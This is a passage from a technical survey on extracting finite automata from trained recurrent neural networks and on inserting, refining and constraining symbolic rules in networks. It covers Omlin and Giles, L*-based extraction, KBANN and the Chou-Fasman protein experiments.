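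The usual reply is a theorem. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the states of the smallest DFA for that computation. An online textbook section, *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, gives the result more precisely. If the computation is robust, each DFA state has its own closed region of the state space, the regions do not overlap, and each has some volume instead of being a single point. The textbook turns this into a condition for saying that a network behaves as a finite-state machine. Let X_j be the region for state q_j, and let f_k(X_j) be the set of vectors that the network can reach from there on symbol a_k. For every transition δ(q_j, a_k) = q_i, the condition is

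f_k(X_j) ⊆ X_i

Every point in the old region must land in the new one. Carrasco and colleagues' one-step check for encoded networks tests for this by covering all permitted high and low signals, but the extraction algorithm tests only one point per cell.

Casey's paper also included the corollary that noisy recurrent networks can carry out only finite-state computations. Casey (1998) found a technical error in the corollary's proof and supplied a correct proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular*.

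Kolen and Casey do not contradict each other, because Casey's theorem assumes that the network recognizes the language, while Kolen asks what we can conclude about a network before we know that it does. Most networks in the ten-state experiment probably fall between the two cases. They are too accurate to be chaotic, but a network that fails on some long strings does not recognize the language, so Casey's theorem does not apply to it as it stands. Even where regions exist, they need not line up with a grid of equal intervals.

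The objection hardly matters for one use that Kolen himself mentions, where the aim is only to obtain a good automaton. The researcher can use the network to search for one and then discard it. The objection is much stronger in rule refinement, where the extracted rules are supposed to show what the network has kept.

*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, a 2023 paper on networks trained on regular languages, found that piecewise linear boundaries could usually separate the hidden state vectors of different automaton states. But the vectors for one state could form several clusters, and a single cluster could cross the boundary between two states. The results depended heavily on the clustering method and its settings.

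### Learning the automaton from the network's answers

An automaton can be extracted without dividing up the network's state space. Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, give strings to the trained network, record whether it accepts each one, and use a symbolic learning algorithm to infer a DFA from the results in polynomial time. They point out that the shortcuts in cluster-based methods can produce a DFA that misrepresents the network, perhaps even on the training strings.

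*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987 that chooses its own queries. L\* queries a teacher about whether particular strings belong to the language, proposes the smallest DFA that fits the answers, and checks with the teacher whether that DFA is correct. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a string the DFA classifies incorrectly.

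For the strings without 000, L\* might first propose a single state that accepts everything. The counterexample 000 refutes this. L\* can then tell all four states apart by testing three endings: the empty string, 0 and 00. After the empty string, the network accepts all three endings. After 0 it rejects the ending 00, after 00 it also rejects the ending 0, and after 000 it rejects all three.

A trained network can easily classify single strings, but it can't determine whether a DFA proposed by L\* matches it on all strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate this check by comparing the proposed DFA with a second one, which they extract from the network's state space in much the same way as Omlin and Giles. The extraction begins with the whole space as one cell. When the two DFAs disagree on a string, the network's classification of that string shows which DFA is wrong. If the proposed DFA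 is wrong, L\* receives the string as a true counterexample. If the division into cells is too coarse, a classifier splits the cell responsible. After an initial coarse division, each split adds only one cell, so the number of cells doesn't grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Weiss and colleagues' method removes the main practical limit of the grid. They tried Omlin and Giles's algorithm with q = 2 on their own networks, where the grid had 2^50 cells for even the smallest network. After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete DFA, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states. Their own method recovered all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. In 36 of 54 trials with small random languages, it produced a DFA for exactly the language they had trained the network on.

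The method is also more faithful to the network, because every state in the DFA is based on strings that the network treats differently. In one test, a network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Extraction found within seconds that the network accepted "25.net", which is not an email address. The first consistent DFA from a coarse grid could easily have missed such a fault.

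The drawback is that an erratic network yields an unwieldy automaton or none. After three minutes on the email network, L\* had proposed a 134-state DFA that classified the training strings hardly better than chance. Even when the two DFAs agree, they may share an error that no tested string has revealed.

### The 2018 re-evaluation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, returned to second-order networks and replaced the grid with k-means, which sorts the state vectors into a chosen number K of clusters. For each state and symbol, they kept only the most frequent transition. They trained ten networks on each of the seven Tomita languages, each with a different random start vector, and extracted a DFA for every K from 3 to 15. The share of the 130 extractions that gave a correct DFA ranged from 50% to 100% across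 the languages and averaged 75%.

The choice of K explains part of the failure rate. Wang and colleagues trained on strings of at least three symbols, and the extracted automata needed extra states to reflect this minimum length. For Tomita-4, the example language, the automata had five states instead of four. Extraction therefore could not have succeeded with K = 3 or 4, which were two of the 13 settings. It was much more reliable with larger values of K.

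Wang and colleagues present the results as an answer to Kolen, because random start vectors made little difference once K was large enough. But Kolen's argument concerned vectors that start close together and then separate within a single network, which training ten networks from ten different start vectors does not test directly. The better reply is that the extractions usually recovered the correct language, which would be unlikely if chaotic behavior were common in such networks.

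They also found DFAs that were wrong and yet outperformed their networks on long strings. One, from a nine-neuron network trained on Tomita-4, was right on 98% of the shorter test strings, where the network made no errors, but did better than the network on longer ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the share of rejected strings grows with length, and the arithmetic supports their explanation. Only about one in 17 million random strings of length 200 contains no 000, so a DFA that rejected everything would score almost 100%. This result is much weaker evidence for extraction than the ten-state experiment.

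### Comparisons since 2022

The largest comparison so far favors clustering. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024), Dave, Giles and colleagues trained 3,600 networks of four types, then extracted 18,000 DFAs by clustering and 3,600 with L\*. On the Tomita languages, the two methods were about equally accurate when the networks were fully trained, but their DFAs differed greatly in size. Tomita-5, the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, needs four states. L\* sometimes produced DFAs with more than 200 states for it, while those from clustering mostly had fewer than ten.

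Dave and colleagues also stopped some training runs when accuracy passed 85%. Clustering still extracted fairly stable DFAs from these networks, while L\* failed on several combinations of language and network. Second-order networks gave the most consistent results. On Tomita-6, their accuracy did not vary across ten random starts, while the standard deviation for the other three network types was between 16% and 26%.

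However, Dave and colleagues measured how accurately each DFA classified strings of the language rather than how closely it matched its network, so a 200-state DFA that accurately reproduced the quirks of a half-trained network would count as a failure. They also compared the best of five clustered DFAs per network, chosen using labeled strings, with a single DFA from L\*. These choices do not explain all of L\*'s poor results. On languages of balanced brackets, some networks were nearly 100% accurate while the DFAs from L\* were right less than half the time, so those DFAs were also poor copies of their networks.

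Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, use a technique from grammatical inference that starts with many states and merges compatible ones. They report faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the query method to transformers, which have no recurrent state. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to infinite alphabets, such as real-valued measurements.

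*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) extends clustering beyond artificial languages. It extracts transducers, which are automata that write an output string as they read the input, and its test tasks include inflecting words, such as turning "run" into "runs". The method clusters the state vectors with k-means and splits any cluster in which the same symbol leads to conflicting transitions. It also adds a penalty during training that pushes the network toward stable states.

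For Lingala, the extracted transducer inflected 97.8% of new examples correctly, compared with 4.3% for OSTIA, a classical algorithm that learns directly from the examples. For Swahili, OSTIA was slightly more accurate, at 56.9% against 52.6%. Transducers handwritten by linguistics students reached 100% on both languages, but each took an expert about forty hours. For Cebuano, the extracted and handwritten transducers both scored 86.5%, but the extracted one had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30.

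## Judging whether the inserted rules survived

The evidence that training can refine inserted rules comes from three publications: the 1993 conference paper *Rule refinement with recurrent neural networks*, Giles and Omlin's longer journal article of the same year, and Omlin and Giles's 1996 article on rule revision.

### The refinement experiments

In 1996, Omlin and Giles found that training preserved the correct rules and corrected the wrong ones, but this finding is based on one random grammar, which they describe as non-trivial. Because they knew the grammar, they could tell which inserted rules belonged to it. The abstract doesn't give the number of rules, strings or training runs, or the rule strength H. The result shows that refinement can work, but one grammar is too few to tell how often it does.

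The two journal articles define an incorrect rule differently. In 1993, Giles and Omlin meant a rule that is inconsistent with the training data. In 1996, Omlin and Giles meant a rule that is not in the grammar. The definitions agree if all labels are right and the strings test every rule. Otherwise they can conflict:

| Inserted rule | Training strings contradict it | Training strings do not contradict it |
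|---|---|---|
| In the grammar | incorrect by the 1993 definition, correct by the 1996 one | correct by both |
| Not in the grammar | incorrect by both | correct by the 1993 definition, incorrect by the 1996 one |

Gradient descent uses only the strings and their labels, so at best it can remove rules that are incorrect by the 1993 definition. The corrections reported in 1996 therefore suggest that the training strings contradicted the wrong rules.

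Whether strings contradict a rule also depends on the other rules. The rule "In q3, on 0, go to q1" conflicts with the label of 0001 only if the network is in q3 after 00. If it is the only rule inserted, training can leave S_3 unused, and the rule then does no harm.

### Comparing automata whose states have different names

The extraction algorithm numbers states in the order in which it finds them, so the third extracted state need not be q3. A researcher can match the states by following both automata from their start states:

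1. Minimize the extracted automaton, but leave the inserted one as it is.
2. Pair the two start states.
3. Take a pair and follow the same symbol in both automata. If neither next state has a partner yet, pair them. If they are already partners, the transitions agree. In any other case, list the transition as different and do not follow it further.
4. Check that the two states in each new pair have the same accept or reject label.
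5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every symbol and every pair.

If training fully corrects the wrong rule δ(q3, 0) = q1 in the example automaton, the extracted automaton has four states, A, B, C and D. The search pairs q1 with A, q2 with B and q3 with C. On the 0 that follows 00, the inserted automaton returns to q1, which is already paired with A, while the extracted automaton moves to the new rejecting state D. The search lists this transition as different. The other five transitions from q1, q2 and q3 agree.

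That leaves q4, which the search cannot reach because the wrong rule replaced the only transition that led to it from another state. Here it is easy to match q4 with D by hand, since both states reject and return to themselves on either symbol. Seven rules are therefore unchanged and one is different. All eight extracted rules match the true grammar, which confirms that the changed rule is now right. In a larger automaton, several states might be left over, with more than one way to pair them.

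Minimizing both automata before comparing them can destroy the inserted rules, though it does no harm if the only question is whether the automata accept the same strings. With the wrong rule in place, the inserted automaton can reach only q1, q2 and q3, all of which accept. It therefore accepts every string, and minimization merges the three states into one. A comparison with the corrected automaton would then find a difference at the first 0 and stop, even though seven of the eight inserted rules were right.

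The comparison can also detect a correction that is only half complete. As described for the training of this network, lowering W_030 is enough to make it reject 000, but the network still returns to q1 afterwards. Extraction then gives a fourth state that rejects but has the same outgoing transitions as q1:

| String | Inserted automaton | Half-corrected automaton | Fully corrected automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
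| 000 | q1, accept | copy of q1, reject | q4, reject |
| 0000 | q2, accept | q2, accept | q4, reject |
| 0001 | q1, accept | q1, accept | q4, reject |

The half-corrected automaton has four states, three of them accepting, like the correct one. It classifies all strings of up to three symbols correctly, but it rejects a string only if the string ends in a run of 0s whose length is a multiple of three. A researcher who only checked whether the rule had changed would count it as corrected, even though the rule gives the correct classification but still leads to the wrong next state.

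If a researcher inserts only some of the rules, the search stops wherever a transition is missing, so it never reaches a lone rule such as "in q3, on 0, go to q4". To check that rule, the researcher needs a string that is supposed to lead to q3, such as 00, and can compare what happens after it.

The result also depends on which extracted automaton the researcher uses. Omlin and Giles often obtained several consistent DFAs from one network by varying the quantization level q. In a larger DFA, two states might correspond to q2, with only one following the inserted rule. A rule that appears in the DFAs for most values of q is therefore better supported than one that appears only in the chosen DFA.

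A more basic problem is that the network may not be equivalent to any finite automaton. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, point out that second-order networks trained on examples can also learn non-regular languages. If the network's language is not regular, every extracted DFA must disagree with the network on some strings. Even if the DFA contains the inserted transition, the network may not always follow it.

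### Weights, neurons and transitions

"The rule survived" can mean that the weights are still close to their inserted values, that the same neuron still represents the same state, or that the extracted automaton still has the same transition. None of these guarantees the other two. Omlin and Giles tested whether the transitions survived.

To check the weights of the rule from q3 to q4, the experimenter records W_430, W_330 and W_030 before and after training. A moderate change doesn't necessarily break the rule. If H is 8 and training lowers only W_430, from 8 to 5.6, S_4 reaches 0.84 after the input 000 instead of 0.98. If the next input is 1, S_4 rises to 0.94, so the network still makes the transition, though less cleanly.

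Conversely, inserted weights can keep their exact values while the rule stops working. Suppose W_200, a free weight from S_0 to S_2 on the symbol 0, falls to −H. At the first 0 of a string, this weight cancels W_210 = +H, so S_2 stays low. The network then has no active state neuron and rejects 00. Training is unlikely to produce this extreme case because 00 belongs to the language, but smaller changes in free weights can weaken a rule in the same way.

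To test whether neurons have kept their roles, the experimenter can run many strings through the network and record which neurons are high after each symbol. S_3 should be high after strings that end in exactly two 0s and contain no 000, and low after all other strings. This check requires the true automaton, or at least a clear definition of each state.

Swapping S_2 and S_3 along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the extracted automaton unchanged but moves the inserted weights from where the experimenter put them. The start vector assigns S_1 to q1, so there are six ways to assign the other three states to three neurons. A network without inserted rules that learned a code with one neuron per state would match the intended assignment by chance about one time in six. In a ten-state automaton, the chance would be 1 in 362,880. Unlike a correct extracted automaton, finding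 the intended assignment after training is therefore strong evidence that the inserted code shaped the network.

A wrong rule can stay active in the network even when the extracted automaton shows the corrected transition. In one possible repair of the example network, training raises W_430 but leaves the wrong weight W_130 at +H. After 000, both S_4 and S_1 are high. S_4 keeps the output at "reject", while the other neurons go on counting 0s as if the string had started again. Extraction initially finds six states, three of which reject. Minimization merges those three because they all reject every continuation, which leaves the correct four-state automaton. The comparison therefore counts the wrong rule as corrected, although the network still applies it every time it reads a third 0.

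Experimenters should keep the automaton from before minimization, because it shows the difference. The leftover rule is harmless to someone who only needs the network to recognize the right language, as long as S_4 stays high. It matters more if they plan to train the network further, because training could weaken S_4 and the old rule could again affect which strings the network accepts.

### What the network would have learned anyway

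A correct rule may appear in the extracted automaton because no other rule fits the training strings. Two four-state automata that accept different languages always disagree on some string of at most six symbols, and there are only 127 binary strings of that length or less. If the training set contains all 127 with the right labels, the automaton for strings without 000 is the only one with four or fewer states that fits, so any four-state DFA consistent with these strings must contain all eight rules.

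Networks can also learn such automata in practice. In *Induction of Finite-State Languages Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn (1992) started without inserted rules, used enough examples to determine the language, and obtained networks that classified strings of any length correctly.

An inserted rule that reliably appears after training is therefore much better evidence that insertion had an effect if the network was trained on few strings. In Omlin and Giles's ten-state experiment, which involved no inserted rules, the DFAs extracted after training on 1,000 strings were almost perfect, so one would expect almost every correct rule to appear even without insertion. After training on 100 strings, the DFAs were wrong more than a third of the time, so many rules were probably missing or wrong.

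The opposite problem arises when no training string uses a rule. Suppose someone inserts "in q4, on 1, go to q1", which is wrong because the network should never leave q4. If no training string continues after 000, the network is never in q4 when it reads a 1, so the labels provide no evidence that the rule is wrong.

The weights that hold the rule still receive a tiny gradient, because S_4 is never exactly 0 after the first symbol, but this gradient does not correct the rule. For example, with H = 8 and a learning rate of 0.5, one presentation of the string 01, which belongs to the language, increases the rule's verdict weight, W_041, by about 0.000002. This slightly strengthens the wrong verdict. Other weight changes may also affect the rule, especially changes to the biases, which every transition into a neuron shares, but there is no reason to expect these side effects to make a wrong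 rule right.

After training, extraction would show the wrong transition, because the algorithm tries every symbol from every state it finds. The extracted DFA would still be consistent with all the training strings. The network has therefore preserved an acceptable rule by the 1993 definition, but failed to correct a wrong one by the 1996 definition.

### Controls that separate keeping from relearning

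Rules that the training data neither confirm nor contradict are also the best test of whether insertion works, because an experimenter can insert contradictory rules into two groups of networks and train both on the same strings. The example automaton allows a simple version of this test.

There are 2,047 binary strings of up to ten symbols. Of these, 1,103 do not contain 000, and another 96 contain it for the first time at the end. These 1,199 strings form the training set. They determine how the network should reach q4, but contain no evidence about what it should do afterwards. The experimenter holds back the remaining 848 strings, all of which continue after the first 000.

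Both groups of networks receive the correct rules for q1, q2 and q3. The first group also receives the two correct rules for q4, so it should reject all 848 held-back strings. In the second group, the rule for a 1 in q4 leads back to q1 instead. These networks should reject only the strings that end in 000 and accept the other 689. Both groups train on the same strings, so if each group follows its own rule after training, the difference must come from the insertion.

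A third group, with no rules for q4, is also necessary. With very small free weights, a network without these rules rejects every continuation, as it would with the correct rules. Rejecting the held-back strings therefore does not prove that the correct rules survived. In this test, only the altered rule produces behavior that the network would not show by default.

For rules that the data do determine, the natural control is an identical network without inserted rules, trained on the same strings in the same order. Its free weights should start at the same random values, but its biases should suit a network that starts from small weights. If the control kept biases of −4 without any large positive weights, all its state neurons would drop to about 0.02 after the first symbol. It would then learn slowly mainly because its neurons start on the flat part of the sigmoid, rather than because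 it lacks rules.

The experimenter can then count how often each transition appears in both groups. If a transition appears in 19 of 20 networks with the rule and 18 of 20 without it, insertion made little difference to the final automaton, though it may still have shortened training. If the counts are 19 and 6, the inserted rule clearly helped. The networks with the rule would do equally well on Omlin and Giles's before-and-after comparison in both cases.

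Repeated runs are important because the free weights start at random values. Even if all ten networks in a test preserve a rule, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. The runs should also cover several grammars, since a rule may be easier to preserve in one automaton than in another.

The test strings must be longer than the training strings. Strings of up to six symbols are enough to tell two four-state automata apart, but not networks, because their states can drift. The long strings must be run on the network itself because extraction can miss this drift, as it did for the encoded network at H = 6.

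### When the training data are wrong

So far the data have been right wherever they contradicted a rule. But training cannot check whether a label is correct, so when a label conflicts with an inserted rule, gradient descent changes the weights to fit the label. The rule is protected only because large weights are slow to change and other strings may support it.

Training on a mislabeled string weakens a correct rule more if the rule accepts the string than if it rejects it. Consider a network that correctly encodes the example automaton with H = 8. If the string 1 is mislabeled "reject", one presentation at a learning rate of 0.5 lowers W_011 by about 0.009. If 000 is mislabeled "accept", one presentation raises W_030 by only 0.0000035. The second change is about 2,500 times smaller because a weight of −H and the bias of −H/2 both push the response neuron towards 0, whereas the bias partly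 cancels a weight of +H.

Rules that end in rejection are therefore much better protected against false labels than rules that end in acceptance. This also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong and the labels are right, since training cannot distinguish the two cases. A refinement experiment should include wrong rules of both kinds, because success in correcting rules that wrongly accept is little evidence that training can correct rules that wrongly reject.

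Scattered labeling errors do limited damage if many correctly labeled strings use the same rule. At H = 8 the network outputs 0.982 for the string 1. If its label is wrong, the error is 0.982, while a correctly labeled string with the same output has an error of 0.018, so one false label affects the weights about as much as 55 correct ones. As the output falls, the errors on the correctly labeled strings grow, and so does their effect on the weights. If all the strings depend on the same weights and the network gives them all the same output, the squared error is smallest when that output equals the share of "accept" labels. With 10% false labels, the output would settle near 0.9, and the network would still accept the strings.

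But a network may learn the mislabeled string as an exception. If 000 has the label "accept" and all other labels are correct, the smallest DFA that fits every possible string needs eight states instead of four. It needs separate states for strings that have contained only 0s so far, so that it can accept 000 but reject 1000. A network with enough neurons could learn this exception, and the extracted automaton would then reproduce the labeling error.

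Omlin and Giles's selection rule makes this problem worse because it keeps only DFAs consistent with the training data. Suppose the network still rejects 000 despite the false label. Extraction gives the correct four-state automaton, but the selection rule discards it as inconsistent. The procedure then has to choose a DFA that accepts 000 or return none. With noisy labels, it would be better to allow a few errors and examine the strings on which they occur.

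Systematic errors are more dangerous because no correctly labeled strings contradict them. Suppose the person labeling the strings believes three 0s in a row are allowed and only four are forbidden. Every string whose longest run of 0s is exactly three then contradicts the inserted rule that leads from q3 to q4. If training succeeds, the network learns a five-state automaton with an accepting state for three trailing 0s. The network has then corrected an incorrect rule by the 1993 definition but lost a correct one by the 1996 definition. The extracted automaton would be the same if the labels had been right and the inserted rule wrong.

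An experimenter can find the disputed label by running both automata from their start states on the same strings, shortest first, until one accepts a string that the other rejects. In this example, that string is 000. Someone who knows the language can then decide whether 000 belongs to it, and so whether the rule or the labels need correcting.

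## Choosing between starting from rules, fixing them and constraining the network

In Omlin and Giles's method, inserted rules only set the starting values of certain weights, and training may change any of those weights. A researcher can instead freeze the weights, limit how far they move, keep the rules in a separate module or enforce the rules outside the network. The choice depends on how likely the rules are to be wrong, how many examples are available and how much harm breaking a rule would do.

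### The same idea without recurrence

While Giles's group worked on automata, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin developed KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), which uses rules to set the starting weights of networks without feedback. Its rules are if-then statements such as "A, if B, C and D but not E", and the conclusion of one rule can be a condition in another. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, turn each conclusion into a neuron. A condition that must be true gets a weight of +ω, and one that must be false gets −ω. The neuron's threshold is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. For the rule above, the threshold is 2.5ω, so A turns on only if B, C and D are on and E is off.

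KBANN gives a conclusion with several alternative rules a threshold of ω/2, so any one of the rules can activate it. Omlin and Giles's state neurons follow the same scheme, with weights of +H and a threshold of H/2. KBANN would need a separate neuron to detect each pair of state and symbol, whereas a second-order network detects them by multiplying the state and symbol signals.

KBANN commonly uses ω = 4, a value that Towell and Shavlik found by experiment. In the recurrent network, a strength of H = 4 is too weak to keep the states apart, but it is close to the value at which a wrong rule is easiest to correct. Such weak rules can work in a network without feedback because a signal passes through only a few layers, although it fades on the way. With exact inputs, a satisfied rule gives an output of 0.88. A rule with two conditions that receives two signals of 0.88 gives 0.74, and one that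 receives two signals of 0.74 gives 0.48, so long chains need larger weights.

After inserting the rules, KBANN connects each neuron to the whole neighboring layer with weights near zero, which lets training add conditions to the rules. Training can change any weight or threshold that the user hasn't fixed. The network's initial outputs are confident even where the rules are wrong, so Towell and Shavlik replaced the squared error with cross-entropy. They report that this shortened training and improved accuracy on new examples.

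### What the rules added in gene finding

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two DNA tasks. One was to recognize promoters, short sequences that precede genes, in strings of 57 nucleotides. The rules, which a colleague took from the biological literature, require two contact regions and a suitable DNA shape. They are so strict that none of the 53 promoters in the data satisfies them. The other task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when it makes a protein.

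| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples available | 106 | 3,190 |
| Accuracy of the rules alone | 50% | 61% |
| KBANN's advantage with few training examples | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| KBANN's advantage with the largest training set | about 4 points | about −2 points |

The advantage is the gain in accuracy on new examples, in percentage points, over an ordinary network with random starting weights. On the promoter task, KBANN needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80. The ordinary network needed more than 50 to get close to its own final error rate.

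In an earlier test on promoters, KBANN misclassified 4 of the 106 sequences and an ordinary network misclassified 8, a difference of only four, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1990). The test classified each sequence after training on the other 105. The 1994 comparison is more reliable because it repeats training with many starting weights and orders of the examples, but it still uses the same 106 sequences.

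Towell and Shavlik offer two explanations for the reversal on splice junctions: the rules were sparse, and the rules may have kept the network from finding a solution far from the one they describe. With thousands of examples, an ordinary network could find a better solution by itself. Using rules to set the starting weights is therefore most useful when examples are scarce.

A control experiment tested whether the rules help only by giving the network a suitable shape. Networks with KBANN's neurons and connections but random weights learned more slowly than KBANN and were less accurate on new promoters. Another control started with ordinary networks connected only to the inputs mentioned in the rules. Adding back 15% of the missing connections made them better than fully connected networks but still worse than KBANN. So neither the shape nor the choice of inputs explains the whole benefit.

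KBANN also did better than programs that edit rules directly. With 80 training examples, its error rate on promoters was 7.5%, compared with 14.2% for FOCL, a program that adds and deletes logical conditions. Part of this advantage comes from the learning algorithm, since ordinary networks also beat the symbolic learners on these data. But KBANN improved on its underlying algorithm by a larger proportion than two other rule-editing programs, EITHER and Labyrinth-k, did on theirs.

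### When wrong rules are worse than none

Towell and Shavlik then deliberately damaged the promoter rules. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, and KBANN still beat an ordinary network with one added for every two original conditions. Reversing conditions did much more harm, and after 30% of them were reversed, KBANN was worse than a network without rules. It also lost its advantage when they deleted more than about 10% of the rules.

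These results favor rules that are too strict. Both sets of DNA rules were too strict even before anyone damaged them, and Towell and Shavlik concluded that KBANN works best with such rules. The wrong rule in the example automaton, "in q3, on 0, go to q1", instead makes the network accept strings it should reject, so the tolerance for irrelevant conditions is little evidence of how easily training would correct that error.

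An artificial problem in Towell and Shavlik's 1993 article on rule extraction shows more clearly that an incorrect starting rule can prevent a network from learning. The problem has 432 examples with six features each, and an example belongs to the class if exactly two of the features have particular values. The researchers altered the correct rule in 15 ways and trained a network from each version. Seven of the networks could not learn even their training examples. Replacing a single necessary condition with an unnecessary one was enough to cause this.

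An ordinary network with random weights reliably learned the same problem from 47% of the examples. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that a network with bad rules would fall back to learning without them, but it got stuck in a local minimum, where every small change in the weights increases the error. Training can therefore fail to correct a rule even when it is allowed to change it. Someone who starts from doubtful rules should also train networks without them and compare the results.

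The 1993 article also examined which rules survived training. Its extraction method groups the weights into each neuron by size, replaces each weight with its group's average and removes groups that make no difference. It then adjusts the thresholds and writes each neuron as a rule of the form "at least M of these N conditions". For promoters, the trained network had dropped the rules about the DNA's shape. It kept most of the nucleotides in the contact rules but allowed imperfect matches.

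EITHER, which edits the rules themselves, also dropped the shape rules. This makes it more likely that the network lost them because the data gave them little support, rather than through an accident of training. The shape may still matter biologically, because 106 sequences may be too few to reveal its effect.

On the promoter training examples, the extracted rules agreed with the network 99% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time when the network was wrong. Automata extraction shows the same pattern, in that a good extracted machine does not reproduce the network's errors. Towell and Shavlik's method also assumes that each neuron keeps its original meaning during training, which they found was usually true in the networks they examined.

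### Finite-state rules in protein folding

KBANN's original rules cannot refer to an earlier state, so Richard Maclin and Shavlik (1993) extended KBANN in *Using Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Improve Algorithms*. They inserted a complete published procedure, the Chou-Fasman algorithm, which predicts the local shape of a protein. Each amino acid in the chain belongs to a helix, a strand or a coil (anything else), and these three shapes are the states of the automaton.

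A transition depends on the previous state and on a window of neighboring amino acids. For example, one rule moves the automaton from helix to coil if the window contains a helix-breaking pattern, which other rules define. The network feeds each prediction back as an input for the next amino acid. It processes the protein in both directions and adds the two results. All weights can change during training.

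Maclin and Shavlik used 128 segments from 106 proteins, with 21,623 amino acids in all, and averaged the results over ten random divisions into training and test proteins:

| Method | All amino acids | Helix | Strand | Coil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou-Fasman algorithm, no learning | 57.3% | 31.7% | 36.9% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary network | 61.8% | 43.6% | 18.6% | 86.3% |
| Ordinary network with feedback | 61.7% | 39.2% | 24.2% | 86.0% |
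| Network with the Chou-Fasman rules | 63.4% | 45.9% | 35.1% | 81.9% |

The rules raised overall accuracy by only 1.6 points over the ordinary network. The gain is statistically significant, and most of it is in strands, which the ordinary network seldom predicted. Much of this improvement doesn't show in overall accuracy, because always predicting "coil" would already be right for 54.5% of amino acids. Feedback without rules didn't improve overall accuracy.

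The network with rules was also better at every training-set size from 10 to 85 proteins. Its lead was surprisingly small with 10 proteins, when prior knowledge should help most. Maclin and Shavlik suggest that such small samples were often unrepresentative, since some proteins contain many helices and almost no strands. They also mention that Zhang's combination of three learning methods had reached 66.4% with 96 training proteins, so inserting these rules was not the only way to improve on an ordinary network.

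Training was easier here in one important respect than in Omlin and Giles's experiments, because every amino acid was labelled with the state the automaton should be in. An error in a transition could therefore produce a correction at that step, without first passing back through the rest of the string. Revisable rules are more promising for tasks with such labels than for tasks with only a single label at the end of each string.

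Maclin and Shavlik left the extraction of a refined automaton for future work. Their results show that the rules improved prediction, but not which transitions remained after training. That may be enough for a user who needs only accurate predictions, but a biologist who wants a better version of the Chou-Fasman algorithm would still need to extract the automaton.

### Rules in a module of their own

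Paolo Frasconi, Marco Gori, Marco Maggini and Giovanni Soda in Florence kept given and learned knowledge in separate parts of the network. In *An unified approach for integrating explicit knowledge and learning by example* (1991), they proposed two cooperating subnetworks for recognizing spoken words. One contains the explicit rules, and the other learns to handle what is uncertain. Omlin and Giles describe a third subnetwork that receives both outputs and computes the final one.

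For the rule module, the group calculated weights that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which ensure that each neuron switches as the automaton requires. *Unified integration of explicit knowledge and learning by example in recurrent networks* (Frasconi, Gori, Maggini and Soda, 1995) describes training as a refinement of these initial weights. The group called its speech results preliminary in both 1991 and 1995, so they are weaker evidence than the gene-finding experiments.

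The automaton for a spoken word determines the order of its sounds but not how long each one lasts. In the group's early model, training could adjust only these durations. This suits speech, where slow and fast speakers produce the same sounds in the same order, but it means that training cannot repair a wrong transition. Frasconi, Gori and colleagues (1996), in *Representation of Finite State Automata in Recurrent Radial Basis Function Networks*, name this as the model's main limitation, since the designer had to specify every transition except the self-loops.

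Putting rules in a separate module does not guarantee that the whole network follows them. Suppose one module holds the automaton for strings without 000, and a second learns a further condition from examples. If training also sets the weights of the network that combines them, it can reduce the rule module's influence to nothing while leaving its rules intact.

The designer can prevent this by fixing how the two modules' outputs are combined. For example, a final neuron can receive both outputs through weights of +H and have a threshold of 3H/2. If the rule module gives 0, the neuron's total input is at most −H/2, so the network rejects the string whatever the learned module does. Training can then make the network reject more strings, but can never make it accept one that contains 000. This "and" suits a prohibition, but a rule that requires certain strings to be accepted would need an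 "or" instead.

### Limiting what training may change

A milder approach is to let the inserted weights move but penalize the movement. Shavlik (1994) points out in the review *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* that the common practice of pulling weights toward zero during training works against inserted rules. In a network that holds rules, training should instead pull the weights toward their initial values, so that the rules stay as they were unless there is evidence against them.

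Towell and Shavlik describe a penalty of this type, though they did not use it in their 1994 experiments. For a weight that has moved a distance d from its initial value, the penalty is

λ d²/(1 + d²)

where λ sets how much the original rules count against the examples. A weight that moves by 1 costs λ/2, one that moves by 4 costs 0.94λ, and no move can cost more than λ. With the ordinary penalty λd², a move of 4 would cost 16λ. The bounded penalty thus makes it affordable to overturn a few rules completely, which is what a researcher wants if most rules are right and a few are badly wrong.

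Enough contrary examples can still override such penalties, so guaranteeing the rules requires the researcher to forbid some weight values altogether. *Recurrent neural networks and prior knowledge for sequence processing* (Frasconi, Gori and Soda, 1995) presents algorithms that produce both a network and a feasible region, a set of weight values within which the network can adapt to the data without losing the inserted rules.

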